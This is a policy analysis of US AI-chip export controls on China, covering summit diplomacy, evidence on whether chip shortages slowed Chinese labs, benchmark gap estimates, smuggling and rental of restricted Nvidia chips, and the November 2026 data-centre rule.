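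The next meeting came closer to a direct test. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on Monday 16 November, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that Thursday. Trump seemed uneasy about the timing, telling reporters as he left for Asia, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used a similar phrase. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved.

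So a new restriction did not stop Beijing from talking about AI risk three days later. But these promises require little of either side. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. An agreement to let inspectors into both countries' data centres would be a much harder test, and there is no sign that either government is considering one.

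Trade was less settled. BigGo Finance says the two sides agreed to maintain a truce that expires in January 2027, but according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a meeting in Miami in mid-December will decide whether the truce continues. If that is still undecided, chip access could come up again in Miami. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

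### China's draft controls on its own AI

On 16 October 2026, between the two summits, China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The commerce ministry said the list was routine and aimed at no particular country. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that the US might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

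According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model with at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. People abroad could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs, and technology that is already public would be exempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but the rule would hardly affect it because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because it has more than 2 trillion parameters and is not open.

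The draft gives Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do, because American companies do not depend on closed Chinese models. Beijing seems more concerned with keeping Chinese technology from leaving the country. 荣 links the draft to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026.

The draft does address some dangerous uses of AI. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Its control on model weights would start at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the control in the US AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS removed a month after China proposed its own. This shared threshold could give negotiators somewhere to start. But both rules were meant to keep models from foreigners, and neither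 would have stopped a laboratory from training a dangerous model at home.

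## Whether the chip shortage slowed Chinese AI laboratories

Most arguments for and against the controls rest on an assumption about whether they slowed Chinese laboratories. If the controls made no difference, there was little point in having them, let alone making them stricter.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is the difference between what Chinese laboratories achieved and what they would have achieved if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Nobody can observe the second outcome. Without the controls, a Chinese model that appears seven months after a similar American one might have appeared on the same day, or still seven months later.

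In the CSIS study, Gregory Allen argues that China might already be ahead of the United States if the controls had never existed. Before 2022, Chinese companies produced more AI patents than American companies did and nearly matched them in highly cited papers and data centre spending. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, and American companies then greatly increased their spending for reasons unrelated to China. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 therefore cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of the increased American spending.

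Comparing China with other countries does not help much either. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Companies in Britain, France and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout that time but did not produce one. Access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier, so a lack of chips may not be the only thing keeping Chinese laboratories from it.

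### What Chinese laboratories say

Supporters of the controls often quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Asked about raising capital in a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this before R1 made his company famous, and he had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective.

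In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute. He explained that China's best laboratories were behind by a factor of two in model structure and training methods, and perhaps by another factor of two in how much they learned from their data. Allen takes the estimate to be the penalty for using H800s, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the gaps Liang described are in know-how. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, so a shortage of chips could have contributed to these gaps, but Liang did not say so.

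*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) describes minutes of a meeting with investors that were leaked in July 2026. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, attributed differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

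DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online, which would be surprising if the minutes were forged. Even if the minutes are genuine, Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame the gap on a lack of resources rather than on his team.

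According to the minutes, Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series GPUs and that most had arrived in the previous two months, so it must have had fewer than 10,000 before then. SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate was 50,000 Hopper chips, equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Either that estimate was too high or High-Flyer was using most of the chips.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described limited access to chips. According to Stellar Moments, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute for advanced AI research as China. These people know their companies' constraints better than outsiders do. But executives everywhere say they need more chips, and those whose companies are behind have a reason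 to blame a shortage rather than their own decisions.

### Limits on new customers

Another sign of a shortage is that DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users in early 2025, when its app became popular. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it lacked the chips to serve so many people. It later reopened sign-ups, probably after buying or renting more capacity.

Zhipu, another leading Chinese laboratory, had the same problem after it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025. Demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the previous daily number, according to the Asia Society article. The article cites this and frequent slowdowns in DeepSeek's service as evidence that the controls are working.

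Rationing by Chinese companies is good evidence that they were short of chips, but American companies have rationed their products too. OpenAI limited the use of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it didn't have enough GPUs, as Allen himself mentions. A better test would be whether Chinese companies' shortages last longer, since American companies can order more of the best chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

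Prices give little sign of a shortage. Dolphin Research, a Chinese investment research publisher, reports in *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) that an October 2026 update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash cut the cost of a typical task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3. The savings came from shorter answers, fewer steps and more reuse of stored results. A company might make those improvements because it is short of chips or because it wants to undercut its rivals.

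Rationing does little to stop open-weight Chinese models from spreading abroad, because data centres with American chips also serve them, as Bresnick points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026). When others serve their models, the laboratories lose revenue and user data but still gain users.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving both the same tests, then checking how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that index, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The index starts after the first chip rule, so it cannot show whether the gap was different before.

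Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in a similar analysis from October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out roughly eight months apart, so the same gap in scores can equal four months or eight, depending on the conversion method.

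The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 (CAISI, 2026), so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

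On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's results on individual tests explain the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
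| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests but was far behind on tests that its developers could not have seen. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are probably a better guide to a model's ability. However, V4 Pro also did badly on the security puzzles, which come from a public website, so familiarity with the tests can't fully explain the gap in its results.

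CAISI's method has weaknesses. It weights five subjects equally, so the single security test counts as much as three mathematics tests combined, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's security score from only some of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

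The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for hacking skills from 70 tests, summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3 and the months after it

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed for a while to have almost closed the gap with US models. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at writing web pages and other front-end code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

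K3 did much worse at harder security work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. The testers called the results preliminary, and the test covered only one narrow skill.

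Some indexes express the gap as a percentage instead of in months, but the reported figures do not form a single trend. Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

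Percentage scores also make the gap look smaller as tests get easier for the best models. On the science questions in the table, V4 Pro scored six points lower than GPT-5.5 but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The gap may have widened again since July. Dolphin Research cites a view in the Chinese industry that K3 cut the gap to three months, but that the gap has since returned to six to twelve months, at least for the main stage of training. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months in late November. Neither estimate comes from a published set of tests, so both are less reliable than the measurements by Epoch AI and CAISI.

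All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading American laboratories have built but not released. According to Stellar Moments, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that Chinese laboratories do well on visible benchmarks and make themselves "feel good" while the real American frontier stays hidden. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute to train them and tend to publish their best work quickly. The true gap is therefore probably somewhat larger than the measured one, which might partly explain why Liang thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind when CAISI had measured a gap of eight.

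### The gap in compute and spending

The US lead over China is much larger in compute than in AI performance. According to figures in Epoch AI's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, US-headquartered cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80%. All other buyers, including those in China, share the remaining 20%.

These figures cover only ownership. Chinese companies also rent American chips, and the same post estimates that they could be using 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents this way, or 3% to 45% of the total. Because the range is so wide, nobody knows precisely what share of the compute in use is China's.

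Spending by Chinese and American companies differs almost as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models would be much further behind than they are. By the formula used earlier to convert compute into time, a tenfold disadvantage would cause a delay of 20 to 25 months, and the twentyfold disadvantage that Liang described would cause one of 26 to 33 months. The average lag is seven months, which corresponds to only about a twofold disadvantage.

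The most important reason for the difference is probably that a company can match a rival's model with less total compute than the rival has. American companies use a large share of their chips to serve customers, while a Chinese laboratory can put most of its chips into training. China as a whole can also concentrate its supply in a few places. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China had enough GPUs to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and perhaps runs several times larger. It forecast that this would become much harder by 2030, when a single model might need millions.

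RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. If that is right, the lag between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of the controls' effect. The controls might do more to limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run, how many laboratories can compete and how many customers they can serve.

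### Other reasons why Chinese models are behind

A lack of money is the strongest alternative explanation. DeepSeek relied on Liang's own wealth until the spring of 2026, and sought outside investors after seeing Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026). In the leaked minutes, Liang said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on compute, although in 2024 he had said that money was not the problem.

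Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, blames both limited capital and the controls, especially for start-ups. The two are hard to separate, because the controls also affect how much money Chinese companies need and can use. Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, and investors have less reason to fund a data centre that its owner cannot fill with chips. But even without the controls, American companies would probably be outspending Chinese ones.

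Liang has also blamed a lack of good training data. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of an unconfirmed recording, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are working on labelled data. He thinks American companies are ahead because they started earlier, and that neither money nor chips limits how fast DeepSeek can catch up. But he also says that high-quality labelling is too expensive for DeepSeek to match American spending on it. He complains that China divides its resources among too many companies building the same kind of model, whereas the US has about three.

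A shortage of talent seems less important than the shortage of chips. Liang said in 2024 that the world's 50 best researchers might not be in China, but that DeepSeek could train its own. The company built V2 and V3 with people educated almost entirely in China. By 2026 he thought the talent shortage was already ending.

### Why they are not further behind

Chinese laboratories also benefit from coming second. Once OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, other companies knew the idea was worth pursuing and could avoid some of the failed experiments that led to it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Published research helps in the same way, and Chinese laboratories can build on one another's open models. A laboratory that follows can therefore stay a few months behind the leader with much less compute, but it might need nearly as much compute as the leader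 to overtake it.

Distillation could narrow the gap further. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of it in September 2026, although *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said it was not the only explanation for their progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so good at some tasks and so weak at others. Dolphin Research reports that some people in the Chinese industry blame the slowdown after K3 on American companies' defences against distillation, such as hiding their models' reasoning. If they are right, part of the earlier progress depended on access to American models. But the slowdown had lasted only two or three months, and several Chinese companies had major releases planned for October and November.

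Another reason is that the controls kept out fewer chips than intended. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and they also smuggled and rented better chips. Dolphin Research's industry contacts estimate that Moonshot does about 70% of its main training on Blackwell chips it rents abroad. Moonshot's K3 came closest to the American frontier, but the company apparently relied on the kind of chip that the controls were supposed to deny it. K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies can do without such chips.

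The chip shortage likely slowed Chinese laboratories, but probably by months rather than years. Halving a laboratory's compute should delay it by six to eight months, which is about as long as the average Chinese lag behind American models. If the controls alone caused a delay that long, Chinese models would now match American ones without them. That is possible, but money, data and a later start must also explain some of the gap, so the controls probably caused a shorter delay.

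### What would change the estimate

FAI predicted in January 2025 that the controls would have more effect over time, as Chinese companies' old chips wore out and American companies moved to new generations. On that view, the lag should grow as the gap in compute grows. It had not grown by July 2026. AISI's measurements showed it shrinking, and CAISI's figure of eight months was close to the long-run average. The reported slowdown since then fits the prediction better, but it also fits the explanation based on distillation.

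If chips are the main constraint, Chinese laboratories with more chips should produce better models, and models trained mostly on Huawei's chips should be noticeably worse or later. Laboratories with very different supplies should perform about equally well if chips matter little. Outsiders cannot run this comparison properly yet, because few laboratories disclose which chips they used or how many.

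The H200s that China bought between August and October 2026 offer a more practical test. Models trained on them should start to appear in 2027. If the laboratories that received the chips catch up while American companies continue to block distillation, that would be strong evidence that the shortage had held them back. If they stay as far behind as before, critics of the controls would have a better case that money, data or experience matters more.

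## How many restricted chips Chinese companies obtain or rent

Chinese companies use many AI chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Some are diverted, meaning that a seller ships them to a buyer that looks lawful and someone then moves them into China. Others stay in another country, and Chinese companies rent remote access to them. Diversion breaks US law, whereas renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. A stricter rule can therefore end rentals, but smugglers already ignore the existing rules.

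Huawei's orders from TSMC through shell companies were diversion too, but the estimates below count only finished AI chips.

### How smugglers get past the paperwork

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Many others pass through a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then a distributor, then one of many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

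Each sale produces invoices, shipping documents and a statement of who will use the chips. A front company in Malaysia, for example, can say it wants servers for its own data centre, then have a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) send them on to China. The documents for the shipment to Malaysia may all be in order. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective way to find out where chips are, because companies can forge papers and hide their owners.

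Visiting the data centre works better, but smugglers have found ways to fool inspectors. Allen told a House committee about a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that defendants in another case had set up non-working replicas with the right labels and that one of them had posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list would find nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend also checking that the machines work.

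Nvidia and the server builders are legally liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. But they must ask questions when a deal looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

### What journalists and prosecutors have found

Allen says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

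The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when the US was not allowing H20 sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise them. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

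Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is also consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because countries' trade records often disagree.

American prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- In August 2025, they charged two Chinese nationals living in California who had allegedly used freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia to get Nvidia chips into China. The scheme allegedly began in October 2022 and lasted almost three years, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*.

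- In March 2026, they charged three people linked to Super Micro over servers worth $2.5 billion that went to a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of these reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

- On 1 October 2026, they announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a small Californian server company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

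- On 8 December 2026, they added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. They allege that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's own companies develops parts for missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and one other defendant are at large.

The Lui case shows how slowly enforcement can work. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in early 2024. According to the indictment, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official in an email that March that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Lui was arrested two and a half years later. If all the servers in the scheme cost about as much as those 27 and held eight chips each, the scheme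 moved about 8,500 chips.

Apart from a few guilty pleas, courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

### Megaspeed and the inquiry into Nvidia

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is the most disputed case. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in places that Nvidia had not checked.

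The government was slow to act against Megaspeed. It began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with its former chief executive, Alice Huang. The listing also covers six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

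| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Bloomberg and C4ADS, from trade records | Well documented |
| There is a "significant risk" that it diverts chips | BIS, in the Entity List rule | An official finding about risk; the rule does not say that diversion occurred |
| The Super Micro defendants diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers | Prosecutors | Not yet tested in court |
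| The Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS | Press reports | Based on leaks |
| Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence | Unnamed US officials | Beijing denies it |

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS worded the rule carefully. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that investigations in the US and Singapore were still open in late November.

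For export policy, the spying allegation matters less than what Nvidia knew and when. If Nvidia had good reason to think that Megaspeed was sending chips to China and kept selling to it, Nvidia may have broken the existing rules. If it had no such reason, the case shows that a seller can follow the rules and still lose track of tens of thousands of chips. Nothing published so far shows which is true. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed. The company's new caution about China may therefore not last.

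The reported pause differs from the failures of 2022 to 2024, when BIS was short of staff, because this time the Commerce Department reportedly had a promising case and chose not to pursue it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, repeats reports that the department delayed the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted the listing.

### Estimates of the total

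Three estimates attempt to include the smuggling that nobody has discovered.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

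Epoch AI estimated its total for smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as smuggled in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but both methods rely on guesses.

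The most important guess is what share of diversion comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so the total would change a lot if the allegations in either case proved false. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but the December indictment links them, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

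If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. That would be three times the processing power of all the H20s China had legally imported before the April 2025 restriction, and equivalent to more than 300 clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. But the chips went to many buyers, and one seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. Training a frontier model is harder with many small batches of chips than with one large delivery.

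Amodei argued in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 170,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. In the cases it lists, Hopper chips cost about $25,000 each, and chips in mixed shipments that included Blackwells cost a little over $30,000 each. At those prices, the chips smuggled over the two years were worth about $13 billion, with a range of roughly $6 billion to $31 billion.

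Smugglers probably moved more than $10 billion of chips in two years. They did not hide all of it, since the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list come to about $5 billion. Amodei was right that trade on this scale leaves traces, but investigators usually found those traces only after the chips had gone. His larger point, that smuggling would not supply millions of chips, has been correct so far, since even the top of Epoch AI's range is about 1.1 million.

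### Renting chips in other countries

Renting was legal because BIS did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company that could not import a B200 could therefore use one in Malaysia or Japan. BIS gave this interpretation of "export" in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate the chip controls by years.

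Large Chinese companies have rented restricted chips openly. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These are equivalent to roughly 37,500 H100s, nearly as many as the smugglers reported on by the Financial Times moved in three months. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and much of the capacity there is committed to Chinese customers for five to seven years. At least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state have also sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

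Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data instead of sending it over a network, and that they planned to build models there and take them home.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to be of much use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts everything available to Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If that is right, the amount they rent is probably well towards the bottom of the first range. Rented chips may still provide about as much computing power as smuggled ones, or more.

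### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue found a way to tell which kind of chip a company used to start training a model, using only the model's published weights. He describes the method in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training starts, a computer fills the model with random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a single starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A GPU divides this work among its cores, and the number of cores affects which number ends up in which part of the model. The H800 has 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

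Training then changes the numbers, but a faint resemblance to the original ones remains. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for the one that best matched each model. A weak resemblance is enough because models are so large. If a candidate has a correlation of *r* with *N* weights, it stands about

*r* × √*N*

standard deviations above what chance would normally produce. With a million weights, a correlation of only 0.05 is 50 standard deviations above chance.

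In a search this large, the best match by chance should reach about 8 standard deviations, but the matches for six recent Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct for all of them.

| Company | Last model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips for training |
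|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 2,000–3,000 for K3 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it, so the six models may come from only five main training runs. Among the models DePue could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper.

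This is good evidence that the four companies had access to Blackwell chips. It is slightly weaker evidence that they trained the models on them, since a company could create the starting numbers on one kind of chip and train on another, though it would have little reason to. A specially configured AMD chip could in theory leave the same trace, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other models. DePue estimated the number of chips from each model's size and training data. For V3, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

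The analysis cannot show where the chips were. DePue estimates that the five training runs needed fewer than 10,000 Blackwell chips even if they all ran at once, which is fewer than Tencent's single deal in Japan covered. The companies could have rented all of these chips lawfully. Industry contacts had already told Dolphin Research that Moonshot rents Blackwell chips abroad. US officials had also alleged, without publishing technical evidence, that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips. The method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek used smuggled H100s for V3.

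### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule keeps BIS's view that renting out a chip is not an export, but it restricts shipping chips to data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or in about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes.

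An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses the same conversion for an earlier rule. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 300 B200s. The threshold is about 214 B300s.

The limit is low enough to make frontier training difficult. The cluster that trained V3 had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. With 760 H800s, V3's main training run would have taken almost five months instead of 54 days. All of DePue's central estimates for the newer models are also above the limit. But 760 H100s can serve many customers, and a company could rent that many at each of several unconnected data centres, so the rule restricts inference much less than training.

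Morrison Foerster explains several details that make the rule harder to avoid:

- It counts linked data centres together if they share work and data as a single system.
- It applies if a data centre changes its customers after it has received the chips.
- It covers chips that a company has built into a foreign product, however small a part of the product they are.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This part of the rule targets smuggling as well as rental.

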